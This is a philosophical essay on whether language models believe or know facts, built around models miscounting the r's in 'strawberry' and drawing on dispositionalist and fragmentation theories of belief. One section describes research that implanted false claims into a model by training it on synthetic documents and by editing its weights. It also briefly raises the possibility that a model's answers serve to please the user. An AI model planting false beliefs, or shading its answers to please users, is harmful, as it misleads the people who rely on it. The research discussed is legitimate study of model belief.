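The main objection to the distinction is that it can make claims about knowledge impossible to refute. If a defender says a model knows chemistry and blames every wrong answer on the wording, the tokenizer or a lack of time, no exam result could count against the claim. But if a model that knows chemistry would fail the exam as often as one that doesn't, a pass isn't evidence of knowledge either.

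Defining competence as what a model can do under ideal conditions credits it with too much, unless the definition limits what those conditions can include. If they include further training, a model is competent at everything it could learn. By that standard, an English speaker who has never heard Mandarin is competent in it because they could take lessons.

The three conditions answer most of this objection. They exclude teaching, and they can lead to negative verdicts, as they did for Nim Chimpsky and the programs that compared shapes. Cappelen and Dever also deny giving models a "blank check". They would not credit ELIZA, an early chatbot, with real conversational abilities, because its methods were too narrow and inflexible.

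A defender can still propose a new obstacle whenever an old one fails to explain the error. Firestone concedes that some future test might reveal an ability that all earlier tests missed. But each time researchers remove an obstacle and the error persists, fewer obstacles are left to propose, and a defender with no evidence for another should accept that the ability is probably missing.

A defender of the model can also make a narrower claim about what it knows. Cappelen and Dever imagine a safecracker who can open mechanical and digital locks but not biometric ones. Crediting him with that narrower skill is more useful than crediting him with the ability to open any safe. Similarly, if a model keeps failing at tasks involving letters after researchers remove every plausible obstacle, it may still know what words mean and how people use them, but not how to spell them.

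### Correct answers without competence

Correct answers need the same scrutiny. Millière and Rathkopf describe a model that relies on a giant table of memorised sums. It would add correctly until someone asked for a sum not in the table. Millière and Buckner discuss "Blockhead", Ned Block's imaginary machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up a stored reply to every possible input. They point out that language models are not literally Blockheads, since they can memorise only a limited amount and they produce text not found in their training data. But models do memorise some passages word for word.

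A model that has only memorized a word's letter count has not shown that it can count letters, and less familiar words test that better. A method that works on new words shows that ability, even if a person would not use it. Millière and Rathkopf call it "mechanistic chauvinism" to dismiss a model's success just because the model reached it in an unfamiliar way.

A second chance to answer can produce a false success. Cappelen and Dever recall Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by stamping his hoof but was responding to small changes in his trainer's posture. A user who asks "are you sure?" only after wrong answers gives a model the same kind of cue. Testers can avoid this by asking the question just as often after right answers.

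## Belief as a pattern of dispositions

Some philosophers, called dispositionalists, think that to believe something is to have certain tendencies to act and react. On their view, a full list of those tendencies would settle what someone believes, because belief involves no further state underlying them. By contrast, people who blame a miscount on ignorance and people who blame it on performance both treat the answer as evidence of some underlying state. Since knowing something requires believing it, dispositionalism also bears on whether a miscounting model could know the count claim.

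### The stereotype of a belief

Salt is soluble because it would dissolve in water, even if it never leaves the jar. Character traits are dispositions too. Being hot-tempered means tending to get angry over small things, cool off slowly after a fight, and so on. Eric Schwitzgebel's *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002) applies this idea to belief. Each belief has a "dispositional stereotype", the cluster of dispositions people associate with it, and believing something means matching its stereotype closely enough.

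His main example is the belief that there is beer in the fridge. Its stereotype includes three kinds of disposition:

- Behavioural dispositions, such as saying that there is beer in the fridge, or going there when you want one.
- Cognitive dispositions, such as concluding that there is beer in the house.
- Phenomenal dispositions, which are tendencies to have conscious experiences, such as surprise at finding no beer.

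No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for having a belief. The more of the dispositions someone has, and the more central those are to the stereotype, the more accurate it is to say that they have the belief. How close the match must be depends on why you are asking. Schwitzgebel describes a child who has read that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620 but isn't sure whether the Pilgrims were religious refugees, warriors or Native Americans. It is fair to say that she believes they landed in 1620 if the question is how she will do in a quiz on dates, but not if the question is whether she understands the history.

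Some people match about half of a stereotype. Ellen, who studied Spanish at school, sincerely agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, yet she correctly uses "anarquista" as a masculine noun when the anarchist is a man. Schwitzgebel calls this in-between belief and distinguishes it from being unsure. Ellen is quite confident of the rule in a debate but readily breaks it in conversation, which is different from being 60% confident of it. He thinks that once we have described what she would do in each situation, there is no further fact about what she really believes.

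Forgetting can produce the same condition. Schwitzgebel was gradually forgetting an old phone number. He had once been able to recite it easily but could now recall it only with a prompt, and he expected that later he might only be able to pick it out from a list.

### What counts as an excuse

Dispositions take effect only if all else is equal, a condition philosophers call a ceteris paribus clause. If Joe is stingy, he may not offer a thirsty guest a beer even though he believes there is some in the fridge. His stinginess is an excusing condition, because it explains his silence without suggesting that he lacks the belief. A fully excused failure doesn't count against the belief at all. Other clear excuses are that Joe didn't hear a question about the beer, doesn't speak the language it was asked in or has blacked out.

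Schwitzgebel regards distraction, ignorance of a related topic and faulty reasoning as weaker excuses, which often leave it unclear what someone believes. He doubts that any rule could sort good excuses from bad ones, but he suggests considering how widely the rest of the pattern is likely to break down, given this failure, and how much the affected situations matter. If Joe has beer but says he has none, and he isn't lying, hasn't misunderstood and is under no outside pressure, the natural conclusion is that he doesn't realise he has it.

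### Belief without consciousness

Phenomenal dispositions make this account hard to apply to language models, since it is disputed whether a model could have conscious experiences. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”* (2025), Schwitzgebel separates this problem from the rest of his view. Superficialism about belief is the view that what someone believes depends only on readily observed facts, not on deeper facts about the brain or other machinery. An alien with entirely different insides could believe that plaid dungarees are hideous, so long as it recoiled from them, refused to buy them and thought less of people who wore them.

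Schwitzgebel counts conscious experience as part of this surface, so for him a system with no experiences could be an in-between believer at best. For such systems he proposes the term "belief*", which drops the requirement of consciousness. A language model believes* something if it:

1. consistently says so when asked directly;
2. frequently says things that fit with it when it bears on another topic;
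3. rarely denies it or professes ignorance of it;
4. commonly draws its obvious consequences when they matter to what it is writing; and
5. keeps doing all this unless it meets new evidence.

In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, gave iron the atomic number of cobalt, and then concluded that the answer was cobalt. He took such inconsistencies to show that the models of the time did not meet his conditions in general, although they might for common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Newer models may well do better, but his approach still requires judging each claim separately, because a model can believe* that Paris is the capital without having any belief* about manganese's place in the periodic table or the letters in "strawberry".

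Interpretationism, associated with Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, is closely related to this view. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, quote Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's (2025) formulation, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) points out that the two views differ in emphasis, but both attribute beliefs based on how an agent is disposed to act.

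The formula assigns beliefs and desires together. A rational agent that had the spelling in mind, could count to three and wanted to answer correctly would not say "two". An interpreter of a model that gives this answer therefore has to give up one of these assumptions or accept a lapse in rationality. The interpretation's predictions only have to be good enough, so a single lapse does little to undermine it, but many different answers to the same question would undermine it a lot. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein call this sort of instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. They consider the reply that a model's varying answers may serve a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and so may not reflect what it believes. This reply is hard to apply to letter counts, because a user who asks for the number of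 r's has no reason to be pleased by a wrong answer.

### The count claim, disposition by disposition

Suppose a model answers "two" whenever someone asks outright how many r's "strawberry" has. It spells the word correctly on request, and it answers "three" once the letters are in the text. The table compares this model with the stereotype for believing that "strawberry" has three r's.

| Disposition | The miscounting model |
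| --- | --- |
| Says "three" when asked outright | Lacks it, and says "two" |
| Agrees that the word has three r's when someone suggests it, and rejects other numbers | Unknown, since people can often recognise what they can't recall |
| Concludes that the word has more r's than "cherry" | Unknown, and it might reach this conclusion by spelling both words |
| Sticks to "three" under challenge | Lacks it in direct answers, and may have it once the letters are written out |
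| Says "three" after spelling the word | Has it |
| Feels surprise at seeing the word with only two r's | Lacks it unless models have conscious experiences |

The table leaves out the disposition to write "strawberry" with three r's. In a person, this would be good evidence of knowing how many r's the word has. But a model usually writes the word by choosing token 101830, which the tokenizer converts into letters, so the correct spelling doesn't show that the model knows the number of r's.

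The model lacks the most central disposition, the one in the first row. It also answers "two" every time, which is worse than not answering because it partly matches the stereotype for a rival belief, that "strawberry" has two r's. The model is at best an in-between believer of the count claim, and someone who wants to rely on its direct answers could more simply say that it doesn't believe the claim.

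Tokenization would excuse the failure if it kept the model from expressing a belief it already had. But a model that already believed the claim about the letter count wouldn't need to see the letters to state it, just as someone who already believes there is beer in the fridge doesn't need to look inside before saying so.

The central disposition in believing that a word is spelled a certain way is to spell it that way when asked, and the model does this. When it miscounts the letters, it departs from the stereotype for that belief only by failing to draw a consequence of the spelling, and having to answer at once is a reasonable excuse.

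### Answering only after spelling the word out

In 1994 the philosopher Robert Audi distinguished dispositional beliefs from dispositions to believe. A dispositional belief is one you already hold but aren't thinking about, such as the belief that Norway is north of Italy. A disposition to believe is a readiness to form a new belief when the question comes up.

In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) draw a similar distinction and suggest a way to test for it. Someone who believes that there are eight planets may never have considered whether there are fewer than 127. If they have stored the first claim and have to infer the second, they should take longer to confirm the second. For a model, the nearest equivalent to response time is how much it has to write before it answers. If it can begin its reply with "three", it may have stored the count, but if it can answer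 only after writing out the letters, it probably inferred it. This test is imperfect because a model can also do some inference in its layers before it writes anything.

By this distinction, the model in the table has a dispositional belief about the spelling but only a disposition to form a belief about the count. Once it has written the letters and the answer, it can use the count for the rest of the conversation, but a new conversation starts without it. Goldstein and Levinstein locate a model's dispositional representations in its weights. They locate its occurrent representations, those active at a given moment, in the numbers it computes while responding to a prompt. In their terms, the model could have an occurrent belief in the count claim without ever having had a dispositional one.

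Few literate adults had a stored belief about how many r's are in "strawberry" before it became a famous question, but they could spell the word, so they were disposed to form one. We don't expect people to have had the belief all along, so it would be unfair to expect this of a model.

Schwitzgebel would not draw a sharp line between believing the count claim and not believing it. He thinks there need not be a yes-or-no answer to whether someone who believes that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten or fewer than 127. On his account, a model moves closer to believing the count claim as it becomes quicker and more reliable at using the count in different tasks. A reasoning model that always spelled words out where the user couldn't see and always answered "three" would match much of the stereotype, even if it worked out the count afresh each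 time. It would fall short if it used the count only when asked about letters.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Researchers can test whether a model's behaviour has enough of a pattern for talk of belief to be useful. Smolin and Wilder tried to predict nine models' answers to many different prompts from a single number, which they interpret as a degree of belief.

The study used 500 cases in each of three domains. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. For every case, each model answered 16 prompts. Three asked how likely the event was, with the answer given as a number in one, a range in another and a verbal rating such as "somewhat likely" in the third. The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether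 to screen the patient or whether to accept a bet at given odds.

Let z, between 0 and 1, be the model's degree of belief that the event is true in a given case. Nobody observes z directly. Each answer aⱼ depends on z, and once z is fixed, the answers are independent of one another, so anything they have in common must come through z. For a yes-or-no decision, with 1 for yes, the formula is

logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z), with βⱼ > 0,

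where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. The numbers αⱼ and βⱼ belong to the prompt and are the same for every case. Because βⱼ is positive, a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely. This restriction matters, since with no limit on how answers depend on z, a single number could encode any behaviour at all. When the prompt asks for a probability, the model's reports vary randomly around z.

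The model is equally likely to say yes or no when logit(z) = −αⱼ/βⱼ. Suppose that for one prompt this happens at z = 0.1, and that βⱼ = 2. The chance of "yes" then rises from 18% at z = 0.05 to 84% at z = 0.2. A larger βⱼ makes the change more abrupt, so the model comes closer to saying yes whenever its degree of belief passes a fixed threshold. The strongest models came closest to following a fixed threshold.

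Smolin and Wilder estimated z for new cases from the three likelihood judgments and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They measured success mainly by concordance, which is how often the prediction correctly orders two cases in which a model's answers differ. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The most capable models scored roughly 0.8 to 0.95, and weaker models scored much lower. The weaker models' decisions also changed with the framing. When the action was called a bet, these models often acted only at a higher probability. This effect largely disappeared in the strongest models.

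For an interpretationist, this is good evidence that the strongest models have beliefs about such cases. A dispositionalist can also count it as evidence, since it shows several behavioural dispositions occurring together. But the study included no letter tasks, and its results may not carry over to them. The prompts for the kidney and Werewolf cases told the model to reason before answering, whereas miscounts often occur in immediate replies. The prompt also contained the evidence about each case, so the study mostly measured newly formed beliefs. Finally, a single z captures coherence, whether or not the belief is true. A model that answered "two", bet on "two" and reasoned from "two" would fit the formula very well without knowing the count.

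The same method could be used on letter counting, where each case would be a word and the unknown would be whether it has at least three r's. If a model gave one answer when replying at once and another after spelling the word, no single hidden number z would predict both. Smolin and Wilder tried giving each case two hidden numbers, which made almost no difference in their three domains but could plausibly matter for letter counting.

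### How far an implanted fact spreads

Another way to study the pattern is to give a model a new belief and see how much of the stereotype comes with it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with 24 false claims, for example that cakes should bake at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). They worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B and compared three methods. The first asserted the claim in the model's instructions. The second, mechanistic editing, made targeted changes to the weights. The third trained the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that took the claim for granted, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

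The tests resemble Schwitzgebel's list of dispositions. The researchers gave the model tasks that depended on the claim but didn't mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven, drafting safety rules for a bakery kitchen or estimating what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. They also told the model that some of its training had been false, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns.

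Mechanistic editing often implanted one consequence of a claim but not the rest. Instructions changed the model's behaviour across many tasks, but the change often disappeared when the model was challenged. Training on documents usually produced a belief that spread to related tasks and held up when the model was challenged. Training on varied documents spread the claim better than training on paraphrases of a single description. The researchers left out ambiguous responses, which may make the beliefs look more uniform than they were.

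Claims that contradicted basic science were harder to implant. After training on documents in which gravity followed an inverse cube law, the model used that law to solve physics problems. When asked to find the errors in a text that stated the law, it could identify it as false. This is close to Ellen's situation, and "in-between" describes it better than either "believes" or "does not believe". (Another way to describe it is that the model has different information available for different tasks.)

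The experiments didn't involve letters, but they suggest how to test a model that used to miscount the r's in "strawberry" and now gets it right. If the model learned mostly from repetitions of one sentence, it may answer the famous question but fail to use the count in any other task. Questions that require the count without asking for it would help show whether the model has the belief.

### Whether dispositions explain anything

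Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum object that a list of dispositions describes behaviour without explaining it. They defend representationalism, the view that believing something involves storing a representation of it in the mind. On this view, someone who can no longer recall a name but still recognises it has the name stored but has partly lost access to it. Someone who can't even recognise the name may have lost it altogether. Schwitzgebel's account describes both people correctly, but the representationalist also has a hypothesis about why they differ.

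The objection is strong in the case of the miscounting model. A dispositionalist can report that the model spells "strawberry" correctly and miscounts the r's. A representationalist can propose that the spelling is stored in the weights and that the model doesn't retrieve it when asked for the count. The second account leads to predictions, for instance that reminding the model to think about the spelling should help, and it gives engineers something to fix.

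Schwitzgebel replies that when we ask what someone believes, we care about what they will do, feel and conclude, so a theory of belief should track those things. If a friend had the usual reactions but unusual internal workings, we would still want a word for what she had in common with everyone else, and "belief" is the obvious one. He has no objection to studying the underlying mechanisms. Psychologists might one day discover what makes people extraverted, but being extraverted would still consist in acting and feeling like an extravert. He adds that dispositions do figure in explanations, as when we say that a glass broke because it was fragile.

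A dispositionalist who gives that last reply concedes something, since "it was fragile" tells you much less than an account of the structure of glass would. Dispositionalism needs another theory to supply the fuller explanation, but the objection doesn't show that this has to be a theory of belief. Schwitzgebel also has a good reason to keep human machinery out of the definition of belief when the question is about language models, because including it could rule them out before anyone had looked at what they do.

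Representationalists have an advantage with models that they lack with people, since researchers have complete access to a model's internal workings. Goldstein and Levinstein note this access but doubt that an internal representation counts as a belief if it doesn't guide behaviour stably across prompts. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, go further, arguing that methods for finding beliefs inside models are too fragile to use without behavioural evidence.

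Dispositionalists and representationalists will usually agree on what a model believes about the spelling of "strawberry". A model that has stored the spelling and one that never learned it may both say the word has two r's, but they will answer differently when asked to spell it, so they differ in dispositions as well as in storage. The two sides would disagree about a model that had the spelling somewhere in its weights but could not produce or use it under any prompt. On Schwitzgebel's view, this model would not believe that the word is spelled that way, whereas a representationalist who takes storage to be enough for belief would have to say that it did.

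## Belief that is available for some purposes and not others

A model that spells "strawberry" correctly and then says it has two r's seems to use information for one task but not another. Some philosophers think human belief is often like this. On their view, called fragmentation, a mind's information is divided, and some of it guides behaviour only under certain conditions.

In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), the philosopher David Lewis gave his own beliefs about Princeton as an example of inconsistency. He used to think that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Lewis explained that different fragments of his beliefs guided him in different situations, and no fragment contained all three. Once he put them together, he concluded that the street and the railway both ran roughly north-east to south-west.

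Robert Stalnaker had a more technical reason for dividing belief, which *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* sets out. In 1984 he represented a state of belief as a set of possible worlds, where a person believes whatever is true in every world in the set. But whatever follows from a belief is also true in all those worlds. "Strawberry" has three r's in every world where it is spelled s-t-r-a-w-b-e-r-r-y, so anyone who believed it was spelled that way would also believe it had three r's. Similarly, anyone who believed one mathematical truth would believe them all. Stalnaker responded that a person can be in several belief states at once, each of which guides behaviour in different kinds of situation.

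Egan's *Fragmented Models of Belief* adds two everyday examples. Lucille can't recall the name of the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*, but if someone asks whether it was Gretl, she says "Yes, of course." A friend of Egan's was watching a film when a power cut turned off the television, and went upstairs to check email on the computer instead, despite knowing that computers need electricity. Both cases would be hard to explain if all of a person's beliefs were "always on", as Egan puts it.

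### The "mt" puzzle

Elga and Rayo (2019) begin *Fragmentation and information access* with the example of reverse phone books, which hackers prized in the early 1980s. These had the same entries as ordinary phone books but listed them by number. A hacker could use one to find out at once who had a given number, whereas with an ordinary phone book he might have had to read hundreds of pages. The two books contain the same information but make different questions easy to answer.

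Memory can work the same way. Jack rarely sees his neighbour Beatrice Ogden, who lives in apartment 23-H. When someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately says she lives in 23-H, but when someone asks who lives in 23-H, he can't remember her name. He could deliver a letter addressed to her, but he couldn't greet her by name through the door.

Another of Elga and Rayo's examples is the question of whether any English word ends in "mt". The question takes some thought, even for people who know the word "dreamt" and can spell it. If someone told them the answer, they could fairly say they already knew it. Elga and Rayo conclude that a person can solve the puzzle without new information, when information they already had becomes available for a new purpose.

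The puzzle is a close human parallel to the miscounting model. Nobody would infer from a person's failure to solve it that they can't spell "dreamt", let alone that they don't know what it means. But the solver has to search their whole vocabulary for the word, whereas a model asked to count the r's in "strawberry" is given the word. The puzzle therefore shows that someone can know a word's spelling and still fail a question about its letters, but it doesn't show that this is what happens when a model miscounts.

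### Why the usual descriptions mispredict

Elga and Rayo argue that ordinary descriptions of belief make the wrong predictions in some cases. They imagine a witness to a crime who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups. When she works with a police artist, however, she just as confidently produces a sketch of a fat man with no beard. There are three obvious things to say about her:

- She believes that the criminal had a beard. Then she should produce sketches of bearded men.
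- She disbelieves it. Then she should pick beardless men out of line-ups.
- She is unsure. Then she should hesitate, which she never does.

It is more accurate to say that she is confused, or that she believes both things, but this leaves out too much. Both descriptions would also fit a second witness who did the reverse, picking beardless men out of line-ups and sketching bearded ones, so a detective who had only these descriptions could not predict what either witness would do next.

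The miscounting model raises the same difficulty. When asked directly how many r's are in "strawberry", it says "two" every time with no sign of doubt, but it changes its answer after spelling the word. If it believed that the word has three r's, it should say so when asked. If it disbelieved this, it should still say "two" after spelling the word. If it were unsure, its direct answers should vary or show doubt.

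Elga and Rayo's alternative is an access table. Each row gives an elicitation condition, which is a question or choice situation, and the information available to the agent in that condition. They use "information" loosely, so that it can be false. Here is a table for the model, with entries invented to fit the running example:

| Elicitation condition | Information available |
| --- | --- |
| Spell the word | It is spelled s-t-r-a-w-b-e-r-r-y |
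| Count its r's at once | It has two r's, or no relevant information |
| Count its r's after spelling it | It has three r's |
| Say what the fruit is | It is a red, edible fruit |

The second row has two possible entries because the answer "two" could come from false information or from a guess. False information should also affect the model's other quick answers, for example by leading it to answer that "strawberry" has as many r's as "cherry". If the model is guessing, it may well answer "two" for many other words.

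Elga and Rayo use "available" to mean immediately available, but the information need not have been stored in advance. They borrow a comparison from Rohit Parikh, who notes that people who want a book quickly may not care whether the seller ships it from a warehouse or prints it on demand. By this standard, a reasoning model that quickly spelled out the word in hidden reasoning and answered "three" would have the right count in the second row.

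### Three rules for reading the table

An access table lists what information is available to an agent and when. Determining what the agent believes or knows requires a further rule, and there are at least three candidates.

In 1996, Lewis tentatively proposed that a person knows something if and only if at least one of their compartments knows it. He imagined two philosophers on a walk, discussing far-fetched ways they might be wrong about everything. Lewis thought that attending to such possibilities destroys knowledge, yet the philosophers still know where they are. He explained this by saying that the compartment in charge of navigation ignores the doubts that occupy the compartment in charge of philosophy. Spectre (2018) argues in *Compartmentalized Knowledge* that this proposal damages Lewis's wider theory of knowledge more than Lewis realised.

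Under the second rule, which Elga and Rayo call row belief, an agent believes something if the information is available in at least one row. They find this rule tempting but reject it because they think the relation between beliefs and access tables is too messy for any simple principle.

Their own suggestion, which they offer only as a useful heuristic, builds on Schwitzgebel's account: it is appropriate to say that someone has a belief if and only if their access table predicts enough of the dispositions typical of it. The three rules give these verdicts on the miscounting model:

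| Claim | One compartment is enough | Row belief | Enough typical dispositions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spelling claim | Known | Believed | Believed |
| Count claim | Known | Believed | Doubtful |
| "Strawberry" has two r's | Not known, because it is false | Believed, unless "two" is a guess | Doubtful |
| Unrelated fact | Known | Believed | Believed |

The rules differ only on the number of r's, so whichever rule is right, the miscount is no reason to deny that the model knows the spelling or the unrelated fact.

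The first two rules make belief and knowledge too easy to have. Under both, a model would get credit for the count even if the user supplied the letters. If the prompt could also state the answer, a model would qualify as believing almost anything users told it. A defender of either rule therefore has to limit what a prompt can contain.

The third rule avoids this problem because a single success is rarely enough. Like Schwitzgebel's account, it leaves some cases in between believing and not believing. But people who ask whether a model believes something usually want to know how widely they can rely on it, and the answer depends on that only under this rule.

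### Facts that work in one direction

Language models have shown a more extreme version of Jack's problem. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained models on invented facts of the form "A is B", for example that a made-up person had composed a made-up piece of music. When asked who had composed the piece, the models were no more likely to give the right name than a random one. The researchers called this the reversal curse. They found a similar gap with real celebrities. GPT-4 correctly answered questions like "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" 79% of the time, but questions like "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" only 33% of the time.

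An access table can easily describe this, with the fact in one row and nothing in the other. But it is less clear that the models had information they couldn't reach. Jack feels that he knows the name, and he would probably recognise it. The models in the experiment with invented facts showed no sign of having the fact in the reverse direction, although they could reverse a fact given in the prompt. They may only have learned to continue one kind of sentence.

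Later work showed that the problem depends on how a model is trained. In 2024 Olga Golovneva and colleagues largely removed it by also training models on text in reverse order, while keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. The 2023 percentages describe models that companies have long since replaced, and they are not a permanent limit on what language models can do.

### Words that a single letter brings out

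In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that models have information they can't always use. They gave six models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families the definitions of 1,503 English and 903 Chinese words and asked for the words. One of the models had first reworded the definitions so that the others could not just recall a dictionary entry.

Each model had 21 attempts at every word. In one attempt it always chose the most likely next token, and in the other 20 it chose partly at random. A word counted as a failure only if no acceptable answer appeared in any attempt. The models failed on 15% to 29% of the English words and 57% to 72% of the Chinese ones.

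The researchers then offered the missing word as one of four options, in four different orders. Words that a model picked in at least three orders outnumbered those it picked in at most one by 11.2 to 1 in English and 4.9 to 1 in Chinese. This is weak evidence by itself, because a model can work out which option fits the definition best. When the researchers replaced the right answer with a plausible wrong one, models chose the replacement 28% to 41% of the time.

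The main test therefore had no options. The researchers told the model the word's first letter, or first character in Chinese, and gave it 20 more attempts. For comparison, they gave it 20 more attempts with no cue and 20 with a wrong one. The table shows how often the missing word appeared.

| After 21 failures, the model received | English | Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No cue | 11.2% | 4.5% |
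| The correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
| A wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

One definition described the belief that countries should manage their international relations without involving other countries. The largest Qwen model answered "isolationism" 21 times. It produced "unilateralism" in all 20 attempts when told that the word began with u, and never without that hint.

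The letter cue helped just as much with the 330 English failures that three reviewers confirmed had only one right answer. This suggests that the letter did more than indicate which of several fitting words the researchers wanted.

It also seems unlikely that the models were building a word from the definition and the first letter. When the researchers gave the first letter of an invented word, the models produced that word in none of 1,600 English cases. When the letter came from a real word that didn't fit the definition, the models sometimes produced that word, but they produced the right word at least twice as often when given its first letter.

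These controls leave two explanations. The letter may have helped the model retrieve a particular word, or the model may have searched its stored words for one that fitted both clues. A letter would also make a search easier, because it rules out most of the vocabulary. Xia and colleagues found some evidence against a pure search in English, where models preferred the right word to others that fitted the definition equally well, but the comparison used only 44 words.

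Which explanation is right matters less for letter counting. On either one, the model must have stored the word and associated it with its first letter, or the letter could not have helped. This suggests that models learn at least some spelling for many words, even though tokens don't display their letters. It doesn't show that they have learned the rest of the letters or can count them.

The study also shows that repeating a question is a poor way to test for ignorance. Another 20 attempts recovered about one in nine of the missing English words, while giving the model a single letter recovered more than three in five. Asking the model to think step by step improved on a plain retry by 31 percentage points in English and 6 in Chinese, even though it gave the model no new information about the word.

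Xia and colleagues also let the models answer that a word was on the tip of their tongue or that they didn't know it. These reports were much less useful, because they did not distinguish the words a model could recognise from those it couldn't. An access table therefore needs a separate row for the question "Do you know this word?", and a model may have little reliable information in that row.

The main limit is that the result may apply only to words. When the researchers ran the same test on 300 facts of other kinds, the cue recovered just 2% of them. A model that fails a question about history or arithmetic may therefore simply not know the answer. The Chinese results were also less secure than the English ones. Under the strictest way of counting, models recognised fewer words than they missed in Chinese, but still recognised more than they missed in English. The study had no human comparison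 group, so it can't show whether people would respond to the same cues in the same way.

### Whether fragments explain behaviour or restate it

Norby argues in *Against fragmentation* that talk of fragments explains nothing. A fragmentationist might say that people act on a belief whenever the fragment that contains it is active. But being active just means that the fragment's beliefs guide behaviour, so the claim is only that people act as if something is true when they act as if it is true.

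A weaker principle, that people act on their beliefs in at least some circumstances, is not trivial, but it doesn't distinguish belief from playing along. Suppose a friend says that "the man with the gold tooth" stole his hat. You know the tooth isn't gold, but you might talk as if it were, to keep the conversation moving. Similarly, a model can play a character who thinks "strawberry" has two r's. This is a serious problem for the row-belief rule, but less of one for Elga and Rayo's own rule, because playing along in one conversation involves only a few of the dispositions typical of belief.

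An access table can also avoid triviality by describing the conditions without mentioning the behaviour they are supposed to explain. For example, "Count the r's after spelling the word" describes what happens before the answer. Someone who tests a model on 50 words in this condition can predict how it will do on the next word, and that prediction could be wrong.

Norby anticipates this reply. He says that once researchers have discovered which conditions matter, their findings provide the whole explanation and fragments aren't needed. He seems right. He points out that someone who can't recall the capital of Oregon may get it from the letters "Sal", and that each memory has its own set of cues. If every such difference marked a boundary between fragments, there could be nearly as many fragments as memories. The letter u helps with "unilateralism" but not with most other words, so the results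 of "Knowing Without Naming" support the idea of limited access better than they support dividing a model's information into a few large parts.

### How finely to divide the conditions

Elga and Rayo recommend that the conditions in an access table's rows be fine enough to capture most of the agent's rational behaviour and coarse enough to describe it systematically. A table with a separate row for every possible wording of a question would only list answers, while a table with a single row for all questions about "strawberry" could not represent a model that spells the word but miscounts its letters.

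A good test of the table for letter counting is whether the same rows work for many words. "Count at once" and "count after spelling" apply to "cranberry" as well as to "strawberry". If typing a word in capitals usually changes the answer, the table should have a row for capitals too. The change has a plausible cause, since the tokenizer will often split the capitalized word differently. If adding "please" changes the answer unpredictably, another row won't help, and the model may be too erratic for the table to be worth making.

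Elga and Rayo allow that an agent may have no single correct table, and that a theorist can choose the most useful one. On that approach, whether the model "has" the count may depend partly on how the theorist divides the conditions, but its answers to particular questions don't.

A harder problem arises within a single row. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, represent a state of mind as a family of credence functions, one for each condition. Each function assigns degrees of confidence that obey the laws of probability. As "Fragmentation and Representation Processing" explains, Jens Christian Bjerring and Weng Hong Tang have objected that this brings back Stalnaker's original difficulty on a smaller scale. On this account, if the information in one row settles the answer to a question, the agent should be able to answer it in that condition, however hard the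 reasoning is.

The "seventeen" video illustrates the problem. If the spelling was available when ChatGPT gave its count, then the information that the word has four e's was available too. Elga and Rayo could reply that the spelling was available for saying the letters but not for counting them. But without evidence besides the wrong answer, this would be the kind of redescription Norby complains about.

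"Fragmentation and Representation Processing" proposes that limited processing explains such failures better than divided belief. It uses an example of Stalnaker's, a machine that receives two whole numbers. One part detects whether the first number is odd or even, and another part does the same for the second. Together their outputs determine whether the sum is odd, but the machine can't act on that information until someone adds a third part to combine the outputs.

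A language model could be in a similar position. It might have the letters of "seventeen" but fail to take the further step of counting the e's. This would also help explain why working step by step makes a difference, since each new token gives the model another round of computation. But the article describes in detail only how imaginary machines process information. To apply its explanation to a real model, researchers would have to find the step that fails.

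### Separate stores of information

Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021), in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, defend the bolder theory that fragments are real parts of the mind. Each fragment is a separate data structure that the mind can use without accessing the others. Beliefs within a fragment have to be consistent, but beliefs in different fragments can contradict each other. New information normally updates one fragment at a time, and several fragments can hold copies of the same belief. Using access tables doesn't commit anyone to this theory. Elga and Rayo designed them to be neutral about how minds work, so that two alien species with completely different minds could have the same information.

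Bendaña and Mandelbaum's evidence comes from human psychology. In a 1994 experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. One message said that oil paint and gas cylinders had been in the room where the fire started, and the next said this was wrong. Over 90% of the participants later remembered the correction, yet 90% still referred to the paint or gas when asked questions such as why the fire had spread so quickly. Bendaña and Mandelbaum suggest that the original claim and the correction were stored in different fragments, and that questions about causes activated the fragment containing the claim.

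Bendaña and Mandelbaum also cite a study in which people guessed, for example, what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and later guessed again. The average of a person's two guesses tended to be more accurate than either guess alone, especially when the guesses were three weeks apart. If people had used everything they knew both times, the second guess should have added little except noise. Bendaña and Mandelbaum infer that people used partly different information for each guess.

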